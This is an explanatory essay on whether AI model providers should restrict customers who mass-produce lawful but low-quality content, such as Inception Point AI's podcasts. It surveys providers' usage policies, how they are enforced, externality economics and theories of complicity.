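# Should AI model providers police customers' lawful but low-quality mass production?

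## The question and the cases it covers

Model providers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run general-purpose AI models and sell access to them. Customers, who may be individuals or businesses building products on the models, can then produce text, speech, pictures, video or software for very little money per piece. Some customers lawfully produce articles, books, podcasts, messages or apps by the thousand, with hardly any checking. People disagree about whether model providers should stop these customers, slow them down or ignore them.

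Inception Point AI, a podcast company in Los Angeles, is a well-documented example of such a customer. In September 2025, the trade newsletter Podnews's *The podcast factory making 3,000 episodes a week* reported that the company published at that rate with four content staff, at an apparent cost of $1 an episode. Its chief executive, Jeanine Wright, was previously chief operating officer of the podcast producer Wondery. The shows covered knitting, pollen counts, local weather and the lives of people in the news. According to TheWrap's *An AI Podcasting Machine Is Churning Out 3,000 Episodes a Week*, the company had eight employees in all, about 175,000 episodes online, 12 million downloads and 400,000 subscribers. Each episode took about an hour to generate and made a profit once 20 people had listened. By December, Wright was citing 200,000 episodes and a break-even point of 25 listeners,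 according to The Star's *Podcast industry under siege as AI bots flood airways* (2025).

If an episode costs a dollar to make and breaks even at 20 listeners, each listener brings in about five cents. Twelve million downloads over 175,000 episodes is just under 70 each, so the average episode would have earned more than three times what it cost. The dollar can hardly have covered wages, though, since eight people sharing $3,000 a week would get $375 each before anyone paid for a model. Most of these figures come from the company itself, and one commentator cited by Podnews suspected it of inflating its episode count. The number of shows is easier to check. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, found 4,749 of them listed on the hosting service Spreaker.

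Inception Point AI launched 325 new shows on one Tuesday in mid-April 2026, almost one in five of the podcasts that started that day, by the count in Podnews' *More new AI-generated podcasts than human ones*. It stopped publishing on 7 May, according to *Inception Point AI Silent Freeze Signals Trouble for Synthetic Podcast Networks*; executives attributed the halt to a platform migration. Podnews' *Was Inception Point AI just a PR stunt?* (2026) reports that by late September the network had 300 active shows and had stopped trying to earn money from them, and that the company had renamed itself Liquid Studios. Wright conceded that some of the earlier publicity had been "a PR strategy to get attention" but denied that the catalogue itself was a stunt.

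Indicator found that an operator working at a larger scale, The Daily News Now!, had published more than 350,000 episodes since 23 January 2026, roughly 11,000 a day.

### Who earns and who pays

The money in this chain comes from advertisers. Inception Point relied on programmatic advertising, in which software fills a show's ad slots and no advertiser picks the show by name. Spreaker hosted the episodes and supplied the ads, while Apple Podcasts and Spotify offered the shows to listeners. All three are distribution platforms, meaning services that show content to an audience. The business news site Quartz points out that some hosts set no minimum audience for joining their ad marketplace, which is how a podcast about cranberries can make a profit from a handful of listeners.

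The customer pays for its models out of that income. TheWrap reported that Inception Point used several large language models, partly to check one another's facts, but did not name their providers. One supplier, Hume AI, which sells synthetic voices, has published a customer story, Greene's *Creating Podcasts at Scale with Inception Point*, that presents the 3,000 weekly episodes as proof that its voices keep their quality "whether Inception Point is creating 50 episodes or 50,000". Hume's product is narrower than a general-purpose model, but like any provider that charges by use, Hume earns more when its customer generates more. The sums are small, though. At a dollar an episode, all of Inception Point's suppliers together can have received no more than about $3,000 a week.

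The burden falls mostly on other people. Advertisers pay for each ad that plays, even when the listener gives up soon afterwards. The *Podnews Weekly Review* raised this point about this company, though Wright says that no advertiser ever complained. Directories have to do extra work to identify AI-made shows. Podnews reported that Listen Notes, a podcast database, had removed 29,435 shows by September 2025 because it judged them wholly AI-made. The Podcast Index, an open directory, now runs its own AI detector on new shows and publishes a list of the suspect ones. Human podcasters face more competition for listeners' attention. Jason Saldanha of the podcast network PRX told The Star that adding shows to a market that already has too many "is not great".

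Listeners lose time to these episodes. Indicator's reporter listened to 19 Inception Point episodes, 202 minutes of audio, and heard startling groans, randomly repeated words, and sentences that made no sense. Where the audio worked, the episodes restated basic facts. One of the company's Spanish-language biographies ended with a chatbot's refusal in English, "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that", which nobody had caught.

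Wright argues that cheap production covers subjects no studio could afford to, and that listeners come back. In an interview, Podcast Business Journal's *Jeanine Wright*, she also said that very few people stop listening when a host announces that it is an AI. If so, at least part of the audience is getting something it wants. But whether or not listeners benefit overall, hardly any of the harm falls on the model provider, which is at the start of the chain and gets paid by volume. That is much of the reason people ask the provider to act, and also a reason to doubt that it will do so unprompted.

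### Four kinds of use

Mass-produced knitting podcasts are a mild case. Customers use the same ability to produce content in volume for very different purposes, and the right answer may depend on the purpose.

Some low-quality mass production is plainly illegal. Weedon, François and Ponak (2026), in *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem*, describe networks of social media pages that post AI-made pictures and text to build an audience, then steer that audience towards scams and sites that harvest personal data. Each picture may be harmless in itself, but the fraud happens later, often on a site that the model provider never sees.

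Other operations are deceptive but lawful, or mostly so. The journalist Jean-Marc Manach, whose work Weedon and colleagues recount, uncovered more than 8,300 AI-generated fake news sites in French. Specialists in search ranking ran them to earn advertising money from readers of Google Discover, the feed of suggested articles on Google's mobile app. One invented story announced the end of French banknotes. The Daily News Now! is a similar operation in audio. It runs at least 433 shows, including Durham News Today, which a listener in Durham, North Carolina, could easily mistake for a local outlet. The network may not be entirely lawful, since Indicator also accused it of ripping off real newsrooms, which may infringe their copyright.

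A third group of customers exploits people without lying to them. A loan broker, for example, could have a model write a separate message to each of 50,000 people behind on their bills, playing on whatever worries each of them most. Every sentence could be true. Weedon and colleagues also document a real case, videos for toddlers. One YouTube channel, JoJo Funland, has published up to 50 new videos a day. Small children rarely type a search, so makers of such videos rely on autoplay and recommendations to reach them.

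Other output, including most of Inception Point's catalogue, is lawful and merely poor in quality. For example, a publisher might have a model write travel guides to 500 towns and upload them all unread. The prose is bland, some of the restaurants have closed, and a buyer loses a few dollars and perhaps an afternoon.

What is lawful depends on the country. In the United States, a business may email advertising to strangers until they opt out, as long as it is honest about who is writing and what the message is. European Union rules generally require a private person's consent first. EU consumer law also forbids traders from exploiting a customer's misfortune to make a sale, so the loan broker's campaign might be legal in one country and illegal in another. "Lawful mass production" therefore means high-volume, low-effort commercial output, made with a model, that breaks no law where the customer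 makes or sells it.

Some real customers also fall into more than one of these categories. In April 2026 Inception Point released twenty wellness shows in less than 75 minutes, on subjects including gambling addiction and panic attacks, with hosts such as "Dr. Mara Lennox". The hosts introduced themselves as AI. Wright had said the year before that a person listens to health material before release, but it is unknown whether anyone listened to these twenty shows. A provider reviewing this account would find both a dull show about whales and mental health advice from a fictional doctor, and it would have to decide about the customer as a whole.

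The dispute is sharpest over content that is merely low in quality. Hardly anyone defends selling model access to fraudsters, and providers' usage policies, the contract terms that restrict what customers may do with a model, already prohibit fraud. With the fake news sites or the loan broker, a critic can at least identify someone the customer misled or pressured, but nobody has much of a grievance over a single bland travel guide. Anyone who wants the provider to intervene in that case must argue either that many such guides together cause serious harm or that a company may properly refuse lawful business because the customer's product is bad.

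### Slop, spam and the Columbia meeting

The popular name for this material is "AI slop". The programmer Simon Willison helped to spread the term in May 2024 with *Slop is the new name for unwanted AI-generated content*, which compares it to "spam" and calls it rude to share machine-made content that nobody has reviewed. Willison's (2024) working definition is AI-generated content that is "both unrequested and unreviewed". Merriam-Webster made "slop" its word of the year for 2025 and, as Willison quotes it, defines the word as "digital content of low quality" that people usually produce in quantity with AI. Wright says slop comes from people who use AI to make as much as they can for as little as they can, "in order to be able to monetize the delta".

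These definitions can classify the same show differently. Willison's depends on how the show came about, Merriam-Webster's on how good it is, and Wright's on why someone made it. Most of Inception Point's content was certainly unreviewed. With eight staff, Wright told Podcast Business Journal, there was "no way we're listening to the overwhelming majority of our content" before release. It is less clear whether the shows were unrequested. The company named its show about whales "Whales" so that people searching for whales would find it, and someone who does that and presses play has, in a sense, requested it. A provider that wrote "no slop" into its terms would have to pick one of these definitions, and a customer could reasonably argue for another.

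Spam, the older word, means unwanted bulk messages or pages, however they were written. So a person can type spam by hand, while slop can sit on a website without bothering anyone. Willison hoped the word "slop" would make it obvious that careless publishing is bad, as "spam" had done for junk marketing. Both take little effort to make and a lot of effort for everyone else to filter.

People still do not agree on how to define the word. On 5 March 2026, Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics and the Hewlett Foundation brought together 20 people from social media companies, universities, newsrooms, advocacy groups and developers of the most advanced AI systems. The proceedings, by Weedon and colleagues, contain no agreed definition. The most persistent disagreements were about concepts rather than facts. Some participants wanted a neutral term, because audiences enjoy some of this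 content and dissidents have used AI-made satire where open criticism is dangerous. Others thought a neutral term would be of little use to people who study harm.

Participants sorted AI-generated content by intent and intensity of harm in a diagram they called the Slop Funnel. The wide end holds creative or productive work, such as art and office tools. The next level is low-quality slop, which covers memes, generic political messages, and "workslop", the padded documents that colleagues send one another. The funnel then narrows to content made to do harm, such as election misinformation, though according to the proceedings this is arguably not slop at all. The narrow end holds scams, harassment, nonconsensual sexual images, and child sexual abuse material.

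Slop lies between benign and clearly harmful content, and the participants thought that rules were hardest to write for this middle category. Platforms know that they must act against fraud and can leave art alone. The harms of slop are diffuse and contested, and it is often unclear which team inside a company should deal with them. Several participants objected that the scheme was too narrow. They argued that if researchers and platforms concentrate on what they can easily measure, they will overlook harms shared by many people, such as the extra time everyone spends checking whether something is true.

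A provider also cannot use the funnel to determine whether it is justified in interfering with a customer's output, because the funnel does not separate legal output from illegal output. Much election misinformation is legal in the United States, yet it sits well towards the harmful end. The French fake news sites are hard to place anywhere in the funnel, because their owners wanted advertising money and seem not to have cared much what readers believed.

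There are three main positions. The first is that providers should police lawful mass production, and refuse or slow down customers who flood the public with poor material, because providers make this possible and profit from it. The second is that providers should leave it to the law and to those who publish the output, because a company that sells a general-purpose tool has no standing to judge what its customers lawfully make with it. The third is that providers should police conduct rather than quality. They would act against a customer who hides behind false identities, deceives people or evades limits, but not against one who openly sells a bad travel guide.

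## What providers' rules have said since 2021

A provider that wanted to act against one of these customers would start with its usage policy. Since 2021, providers have changed what these policies forbid and how they apply them. At first, a business had to describe its product and wait for permission to launch. Now nearly anyone can sign up and start, and the provider looks for violations afterwards.

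### From approval to monitoring

OpenAI started selling access to its language model GPT-3 in mid-2020. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021), more than 300 applications were using the model by March 2021, and it was generating 4.5 billion words a day. OpenAI reviewed every application before launch and required developers to add safeguards, such as rate limits (caps on how much a user can generate in a given time), checks on their users, or human review of the output.

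In early 2021, OpenAI prohibited some lawful products altogether. The changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026) begins on 26 February 2021 with a note that the company had "clarified the impermissibility of Tweet and Instagram generators". The note gives no reason, though such tools make it easy to flood a site with posts.

OpenAI loosened these rules over the next two years. In January 2022 it simplified its guidelines for copywriting and article writing. In October it let developers launch without waiting for approval. On 9 November, three weeks before ChatGPT came out, it stopped asking them to register their applications. It would instead look for violations with "a combination of automated and manual methods".

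OpenAI called the new approach "outcomes-based" without explaining it further in the changelog. One possible reason for the change, judging from the 2021 figures, is the volume of output. The 300 applications produced 4.5 billion words a day, an average of 15 million each. Reviewers could read 300 product descriptions but not that much text, so they could learn what a product was for but very little about what it would produce. Tens of thousands of developers were also building on the platform, and many presumably hoped to launch something.

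Cohere, a Canadian provider, also used to approve customers case by case. An early, undated version of its *Usage Guidelines* required every developer to describe their intended use and apply for permission. It banned automated posting to social platforms, and it banned one person from publishing generated text under many seemingly independent identities. It also defined spam, which providers rarely do, as "sending unsolicited email and messages, or manipulating search engines."

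The Israeli company AI21 asked for no approval but had a stricter rule on publishing. An August 2024 version of its *Responsible use* barred customers from posting generated content "without human intervention" anywhere that more than 100 people might see it. A bot could post freely in a team's seven-person chat channel, but a person had to check each of a Twitter bot's tweets first. A customer service bot could talk to any number of people, as long as it did so one at a time.

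If Inception Point had written its scripts with AI21's models, someone would have had to check every episode. The 19 episodes that Indicator's reporter listened to averaged just under 11 minutes. At that length, listening to 3,000 a week would have taken about 530 hours, which is full-time work for 13 people at a company that had eight. Reading the scripts would have been quicker but still taken up most of the staff's time. Requiring a person to review everything first therefore limits volume in practice, without the provider having to judge whether any episode is good.

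Rules against automated posting online were never common. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) compared the policies of 30 developers of large AI models as they stood in April 2024. Besides AI21, only Cohere, the software company Databricks and two research collaborations, BigCode and BigScience, prohibited such posting.

On 2 June 2022, Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 published a joint recommendation on how to release language models. They advised providers to prohibit "material harm", such as spam, fraud and astroturfing (faking grassroots support). To enforce the rules, they suggested rate limits, content filtering, approval of applications before launch, and monitoring for anomalous activity. Three competitors had thus publicly agreed that providers should police spam, and that limiting how much a customer could generate was a proper way to do it, but they did not define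 spam. OpenAI dropped pre-launch approval within five months, and it had already found that capping the length of outputs did little to reduce violations.

Microsoft seems to have kept requiring approval for longer. Under its *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service*, only registered and approved enterprise customers could use OpenAI's models through its cloud. The approval schemes that remain today are narrow, and none is aimed at bulk content. OpenAI requires approval for national security and law enforcement work and for companies that resell access to its models. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* describes verification programmes for customers who want looser safeguards in cybersecurity or the life sciences.

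### Spam and deception in the current rules

OpenAI's current policy, which took effect on 20 November 2026, bans "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation" without defining any of these terms. Its wording on spam is the same as in the October 2025 version, *Usage policies* (2025). Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) puts spam next to phishing and malware, under a heading about compromising security. The policy for xAI's Grok models, now under the name SpaceXSI (2026), lists "spamming" after hacking, defrauding and scamming. Neither company defines the word.

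Lawyers often interpret an unclear word in a list by the items around it, and in these lists the items around "spam" are all forms of fraud or attack. On that reading, a ban on spam covers dishonest or intrusive bulk messaging, but not a podcast about whales that a listener chose to play. A provider could insist on a wider meaning, but its customers would have had no warning of it.

Google's spam rules for its search engine are much more specific than its policy for its models. According to Gizmodo's *Google's Spam Policies Now Apply to Attempts to Manipulate AI*, the search rules list particular techniques, such as hiding white text on a page or buying a trusted organisation's expired domain to host content of no value to users. Google wrote those rules as the operator of a distribution platform, while its policy as a model provider covers the matter in one word. Google last rewrote the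 model policy in December 2024 and told customers in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that the rewrite introduced no new rules.

The April 2025 version of Microsoft's code of conduct for businesses using its AI services mentions "bulk communications, posts, or messages" only as one means of deceiving people or manipulating them in a way that causes harm, so an honest bulk mailing would comply. SAMexpert, a consultancy on Microsoft licensing, reports that the code's coverage expands from June 2026 to include every model that customers deploy through Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building with AI. The consumer terms for Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, include the plainer instruction "Don't send spam", as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Microsoft Copilot Terms of Service*.

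Anthropic's policy, in force since 12 November 2026, is the broadest. Its line on spam is word for word the one in Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), but the rules around it are far more detailed. Customers may not run fake media outlets to mislead people about where content comes from, spread content through "ostensibly independent outlets" to hide a common source, or plant material for search engines and AI systems to draw on if it misrepresents its authorship or independence. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* adds examples of "scaled abuse", including click farming and running many accounts to evade a platform's safeguards.

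The 8,300 French fake news sites would plainly break these rules. The Daily News Now! might, depending on whether shows such as Durham News Today conceal that one operator runs them all. The loan broker who plays on 50,000 people's money worries would probably break a different clause, which bans deceptive or abusive practices that exploit people's economic situation and gives predatory lending as an example. The broker's messages could break it even if they were all true. OpenAI has a shorter ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities. Microsoft's applies only where the customer distorts someone's behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm.

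The rules apply less clearly to Inception Point. Its hosts introduced themselves as AI, which satisfies most rules on deception, but "Dr. Mara Lennox" has a fictional doctorate. OpenAI tells customers who build advice tools not to imply that the AI holds professional credentials, but that rule concerns tailored advice, and a podcast is the same for every listener. Anthropic forbids misrepresenting credentials in general, but it exempts "wellness content" on subjects such as sleep and stress from the human review it requires for medical advice. Under Anthropic's rules, the fictional doctorate would therefore be a bigger problem than the twenty unchecked shows.

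Anthropic's policy also forbids customers from circumventing "the guardrails or terms of other platforms or services". If a video site limits mass uploads and a customer uses Claude to get round the limit, the customer has broken Anthropic's rules as well as the site's, and Anthropic can act without judging the videos.

Other providers have less detailed rules on this subject. Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* (2025) does not mention spam. Mistral lists neutrality among its principles and bans content that is "deliberately misleading, false, or intended to deceive others". The policy does not apply to its open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without Mistral's servers. The *Change record* (2026) from ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms, lists three operational edits to the policy in June 2026, such as a new form for reporting violations.

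Meta's *Acceptable Use Policy* for Llama 3.1, another downloadable model, forbids users from passing the model's output off as human work and from faking reviews or other online engagement. Meta now also sells access to models it runs itself. The August 2026 terms for that service, which ConductAtlas reproduces, require customers to follow a separate usage policy and let Meta keep their inputs and outputs to detect violations.

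In China, the state has set much of the content of these policies. Klyman found that in April 2024 Baidu and DeepSeek both prohibited users from endangering national security, subverting state power or damaging the honour of the state, in language drawn from official safety requirements. Those requirements covered 31 risks, including the spread of "false and harmful information". The concerns Klyman describes have little to do with poor or repetitive writing.

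### Volume, and the lawful uses that providers refuse

Hardly any provider treats volume as wrong in itself. SpaceXSI forbids customers to circumvent its rate limits, but a customer who stays within them can generate around the clock. PC Gamer's *Use Microsoft's generative AI services too much and it will throttle you* describes terms under which Microsoft may slow down excessive users of its Azure OpenAI Service. That limit applies to any excessive user, whether a hospital or a spammer. Anthropic lists throttling among its penalties, along with warnings, suspension and termination, but it must first suspect the customer of breaking some other rule.

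OpenAI's rule on politics is the exception. The company's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* bans using its services to create campaign messages "at scale" or to automate sending them. A campaign may use ChatGPT to help with a speech that a person will deliver, suggest slogans for someone to speak, or summarise polling for internal use, but not to write campaign emails, texts or personalised advertisements for distribution. The ban applies even if the messages are truthful, well written and legal. For individualised messages, it applies "even if a human reviews them before they are sent", which is stricter than AI21's rule, under which a human check was enough.

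OpenAI's stated reason is to give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI. This argument concerns the combined effect of many messages, each of which may be harmless alone. Critics of AI slop make the same kind of argument about bland articles and podcasts. OpenAI has accepted the argument for elections but has not extended it to commerce.

Academic dishonesty is another lawful use that OpenAI forbids. In many places, a student who hands in a generated essay breaks a university's rules but no law. Anthropic bans submitting AI-assisted work "without proper permission or attribution". OpenAI also bans real-money gambling, which is legal in much of the world, and Anthropic bans erotic chats. Klyman counted 127 distinct restrictions across the 30 policies, and only 40-odd concerned content that might be illegal.

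So providers often choose to interfere with lawful business. Klyman argues that they do this largely to reduce legal, political and reputational risk. One piece of evidence is that 26 of the 30 policies explicitly prohibited misinformation or disinformation, while only 21 explicitly prohibited child sexual abuse material, although all 30 banned illegal content in general. If Klyman is right, a provider would probably act against mass-produced podcasts when they began to embarrass it, regardless of their effect on listeners.

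Anthropic has moved away from banning whole kinds of business. In 2023 its list of prohibited business uses included political campaigning and lobbying. Its current policy drops that entry and forbids particular practices, such as automated calls to voters that conceal their artificial origin. Anthropic now says that it does not "categorically prohibit use by any particular industry or line of business". A content farm, meaning a company that produces cheap articles in bulk to catch search traffic, may therefore be an Anthropic customer if it follows the specific rules. By contrast, Klyman noted in 2024 that some companies' policies kept content farms from using their models.

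### Enforcement

Klyman counted only the restrictions that a policy names explicitly. The totals range from 69 for Anthropic and 46 for OpenAI down to 6 for the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. A long list does not prove that a company is strict. Developers of downloadable models had slightly longer lists on average than the rest (24.5 prohibited uses against 20), although they have few ways to see how people use their models. Klyman suggests that extra prohibitions may burden these developers less because they often cannot enforce them.

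Klyman found "little publicly available information" about enforcement. The best figures came from reports that 14 developers made for a May 2024 transparency index. Ten disclosed some high-level details about enforcement, eight said whether users could appeal, and seven said whether they gave users a reason. Google disclosed that it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy, which mentions spam, though it may have removed abusive customers under other terms.

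More recent pages describe procedures in more detail. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), last updated in May, explains that automated systems look for violations, staff may review what those systems flag, and users can appeal. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, a help page on enforcement, describes a similar mixture and warns that repeated violations may lead to restrictions. Both pages still omit how many customers the company has restricted and how many of those were spammers.

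The undefined ban on spam is harder to interpret without published enforcement decisions. Courts and regulators clarify vague rules by publishing their decisions, but OpenAI and Google publish nothing comparable on their enforcement pages. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether either company has ever cut off a customer for mass-producing articles, or has considered the question and decided to allow such customers.

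In most places, the law does not require providers to police lawful but low-quality mass production. According to Klyman, the EU's AI Act requires providers to disclose their usage policies to regulators and to the companies that build on their models, but not to enforce them. China requires providers to act only against illegal activity, with measures ranging from warnings to cutting off service.

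Even an unenforced rule can have some effect. Klyman expects businesses, which worry about legal risk, to follow usage policies more readily than individuals do. That probably holds for a company with investors and a named chief executive, such as Inception Point, but an anonymous operator of fake news sites has much less to lose.

### Poor quality is not against the rules

None of these policies forbids customers from producing bad work, though a few clauses come close. Microsoft requires customers to test their applications "thoroughly, continuously" and to keep them under appropriate human oversight. It also prohibits scenarios in which a model's limitations make "undesired content" likely. That clause could be stretched to cover a podcast full of random groans, but the surrounding text is about harm to people and society, and the code has no standard for judging whether something is worth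 reading.

Accuracy is the only aspect of quality that the rules cover, and their wording differs on intent. Mistral AI forbids deliberately misleading content, and Google bans misleading claims about health or government services when they are made "in order to deceive". A careless publisher who never read the text has not deliberately deceived anyone. Anthropic forbids "false or misleading information" on medical, health or science issues without mentioning intent, so an honest mistake in an unchecked wellness show could break the rule if it is read literally. However, the clause appears under a heading about disinformation, which usually means deliberate falsehood.

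Providers also reserve the power to act where no rule fits. OpenAI may withhold access where it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users "or anyone else", and Cohere's old guidelines allowed it to cut off customers for harms it had not listed. A provider could probably find authority in its terms to drop the publisher of the 500 unread travel guides. But if the publisher labels the guides as AI-made, invents no authors and sends no unwanted mail, it would not learn from any policy described here that the guides were unwelcome.

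## The case for policing by providers

People who think providers should act want to close this gap. Their economic argument is that the publisher of those 500 guides weighs only its own costs and income, not the harm to others.

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) likewise says that what is good for a user may not be good for society. Its example is fully automated copywriting, which can help content creators but be "bad for the information ecosystem as a whole". The paper neither estimates this harm nor proposes a rule against it, but in it OpenAI concedes that a customer can do harm just by using the model for ordinary commercial writing.

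### Costs the producer does not pay

Call the revenue from one guide *r*, the cost of making it *c*, and the harm to everyone else *e*. The harm includes the time readers waste and the extra work for anyone who has to filter the guides out. A producer who cares only about money publishes whenever *r* is greater than *c*. But the guide is worth making, all things considered, only if *r* − *c* − *e* is above zero. If a guide earns $3, costs $1 and does $5 of harm, the publisher gains $2 and everyone else loses $5, a net loss of $3. (This treats revenue as a measure of what the guide is worth to its readers. That is a rough assumption, especially when the money comes from advertisers.)

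Suppose that 50 of the 500 guides cover popular cities and earn $20 each, while the other 450 cover small towns and earn $3 each. Every guide costs $1 to produce and does $5 of harm. The publisher makes $1,850, but the guides do $2,500 of harm, so the project as a whole loses $650. If the provider charged an extra $5 per guide, the publisher would lose $3 on every small-town guide and drop all 450, but would still make $14 on each city guide. Those 50 guides earn a profit of $950 before the charge and do $250 of harm, so the smaller project gains $700. The charge doesn't affect this total because it only moves money from the publisher to the provider. It also works without anyone having to read the guides or judge their quality. A limit of 50 guides would have the same effect, provided the publisher kept the ones that earn most.

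The charge has to be close to *e*. A charge of $2.50 would stop the small-town guides but let through a guide that earned $5, which does more harm than it is worth. A charge of $10 would stop a guide that earned $8, which is worth making despite the harm.

Producers rarely face such a charge now, and *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) explains why. It models a company that uses AI agents and bears only a fraction of the social cost when things go wrong. That fraction falls towards zero when harms are "diffuse and delayed". A bad article wastes only a few seconds of a reader's time, so hardly anyone would sue over it.

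Those seconds can add up. Weedon and colleagues describe a 17-year-old in Burkina Faso who used OpenAI's video model, Sora 2, to make a fake news report of a coup in France. It got more than 12 million views on Facebook and earned him €7. If each view took one second, people spent over 3,300 hours watching it, and even at one cent an hour their time was worth more than the video earned. This video was deceptive as well as poor, but the same arithmetic applies to anything that earns very little per view. A charge might not have stopped him, though, because he also used his videos to advertise lessons in making them, at about €10 an hour.

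It may not matter much whether the law places the cost on the provider or on the customer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider that becomes liable for accidents at the companies using its AI. The provider can pass the cost on through higher access fees, which leaves everyone's profits and investment unchanged. So the publisher of the guides could still end up paying a charge placed on the provider. But if the provider raised its fee for every customer, those who had done no harm would pay too.

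The main objection to the economic argument is that a charge would also stop valuable work, and most heavy use of AI models is probably valuable. A charity might translate health leaflets that are worth $3 each and cost $1 to produce. A $5 charge would stop the charity too. Each leaflet stopped would lose $2, while each small-town guide stopped would save $3, so the charge would do more harm than good if more than 60% of the items it stopped were like the leaflets. The Institute for Law & AI's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) states the general problem in the heading "More Upstream Interventions are More Blunt".

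Supporters can reply that the charge or limit should apply to bulk publishing, not to volume itself. Weedon and colleagues list some ways AI toolmakers could do this, without recommending them, such as limits on bulk publishing and restrictions on fully automated posting. AI21's old rule on human review worked similarly. A hospital that summarised a million records for its own doctors would be unaffected. The charity would still need an exemption, or someone to check its leaflets. The provider would also have to know what its customers do with the text, which is much harder than counting words.

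### What one provider can see

Supporters think providers are well placed to find this out. Suppose the loan broker from earlier sends its 50,000 messages. Each borrower sees one message, and each email or phone company sees only those sent to its own users. But if the broker used a single model, that model's provider received 50,000 similar requests from one customer and could notice the campaign before anyone got a message.

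OpenAI's early experience gives some support to policing by providers. By March 2022, the company had stopped hundreds of people who were trying to misuse GPT-3. It had prepared mainly for political disinformation and malware, but by watching how people used the model, it also found misuses that were more common than it had expected, including spam for dubious medical products.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should usually place the cost of an accident on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost. This principle fits the case here. If each of the 50,000 borrowers spends ten seconds on the message, they lose about 139 hours between them. If a reviewer at the provider could identify the campaign in half a day, the provider could prevent the harm in far less time than the borrowers would lose.

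The broker could prevent it even more cheaply by not sending the messages, but may have no reason to stop. Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, looks instead for the "cheapest deterrable cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply among those liability would influence. An anonymous operator of fake news sites is hard to deter because nobody knows whom to sue, but OpenAI is easy to find. A forum post, *Principles for Product Liability With Application to AI*, makes a similar argument about customers who could never pay for the damage they do. It holds that with products as dangerous as guns, "it's on the seller to know their customer".

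Both arguments concern much more serious harms than dull articles. Logue's case for no-fault liability covers physical injuries, and the forum post accepts that for small damages the person who intentionally causes the harm should pay. Supporters of policing have to extend this reasoning to a great many tiny losses, where it doesn't obviously apply.

It is also unclear whether the provider is usually the least-cost avoider. The Cato Institute's *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users' Securities Violations* argues that a registered securities firm using a general AI model is far better placed than the model's developer to avoid breaking securities law, partly because it has its own compliance staff. But *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) cites several studies which found that developers tend to be the least-cost avoiders of harm from AI. According to those studies,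 the operator can do less to prevent harm when the developer knows much more about the system. The developer often does know more in the case of accidents, since it may know about a flaw that the operator does not. With mass-produced content, the customer has the more important information, since only the publisher knows that nobody read the guides.

However, the provider need not be the only party with a duty to act. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on the economist Steven Shavell's analysis of accident law to argue that when several parties can reduce a harm, any party that faces no liability will do too little. On this view, a company whose model wrote bad podcasts is not excused just because Apple or Spotify could remove them.

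The more basic objection is that a provider can see a pattern without understanding it. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, call the limit of what a company can see the "accountability horizon". A company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those parties deal with, but may know nothing beyond that. Monitoring customers or asking about their business can help, but only for a step or two along the chain.

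A provider may be unable to tell which customers check their travel guides, because any checking happens later, outside its systems. A tourist board might generate 500 guides and have local staff correct every one before printing, and its requests could look exactly like those of the publisher who uploads them unread. With the loan broker, the provider would at least have the messages themselves, and a reviewer could tell a sales pitch aimed at people in debt from a reminder about a dental appointment.

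Producers also divide their work among providers. Weedon and colleagues mention tutorials that teach people to use Claude for research, ElevenLabs for voiceover and Kling for video, all in one automated process. Each provider sees only part of the operation, much as each platform does. Inception Point also split its work between several models, so its host, Spreaker, probably saw more of the operation than any one provider did.

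Supporters can answer that a provider does not need to understand a pattern before asking about it. It could ask a customer who generates 500 similar guides in an afternoon who will check them, and slow the account down until the customer gives a plausible answer. The tourist board would lose a little time. A dishonest publisher could lie, but that might breach the provider's terms, which the provider could enforce without judging the guides. The provider's position is therefore a good reason for it to ask questions, but a much weaker reason for it to cut customers off automatically.

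### Sharing the blame

There is also a moral argument for policing. A provider can foresee that some customers will flood the public with poor material, earns more when they produce more, and could refuse to serve them. If it serves them anyway, it seems to share some of the blame, even if someone else could prevent the harm more easily.

Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin have given a detailed account of when people share blame in this way. In Lepora and Goodin's *On complicity and compromise* (2017), a short summary of their 2013 book, they define complicity as a secondary contribution, causal or potentially causal, to a wrong that someone else commits. It comes in degrees, depending for example on how close the contribution was to the wrong, how easily it could be reversed and how often it happened. A web page on the book, *Lepora and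 Goodin on Complicity*, sets out their formula for blame:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Badness here means how wrong the main act was. Responsibility depends on whether the helper acted voluntarily, knew they were contributing, and knew the act was wrong. If the helper does not share the wrongdoer's purpose, the second part of the formula is zero, but the first part may not be.

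Providers clearly act voluntarily. Their terms already let them refuse a customer, and Cobbe and colleagues note that providers run the models on infrastructure they control while disclaiming legal accountability for what customers do with them. Some providers also know quite well what they are contributing to, as Hume AI's customer story about Inception Point shows, though this doesn't establish that Hume had any reason to think Inception Point's episodes were wrong.

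Profit is not a factor in the formula, so a provider that gave its model to the loan broker for free would be as complicit as one that charged for it, other things being equal. Payment by volume may still matter indirectly, because it gives the provider an interest in the customer producing more. The two then share some purpose, though a provider can want a customer to send more messages without wanting it to exploit people.

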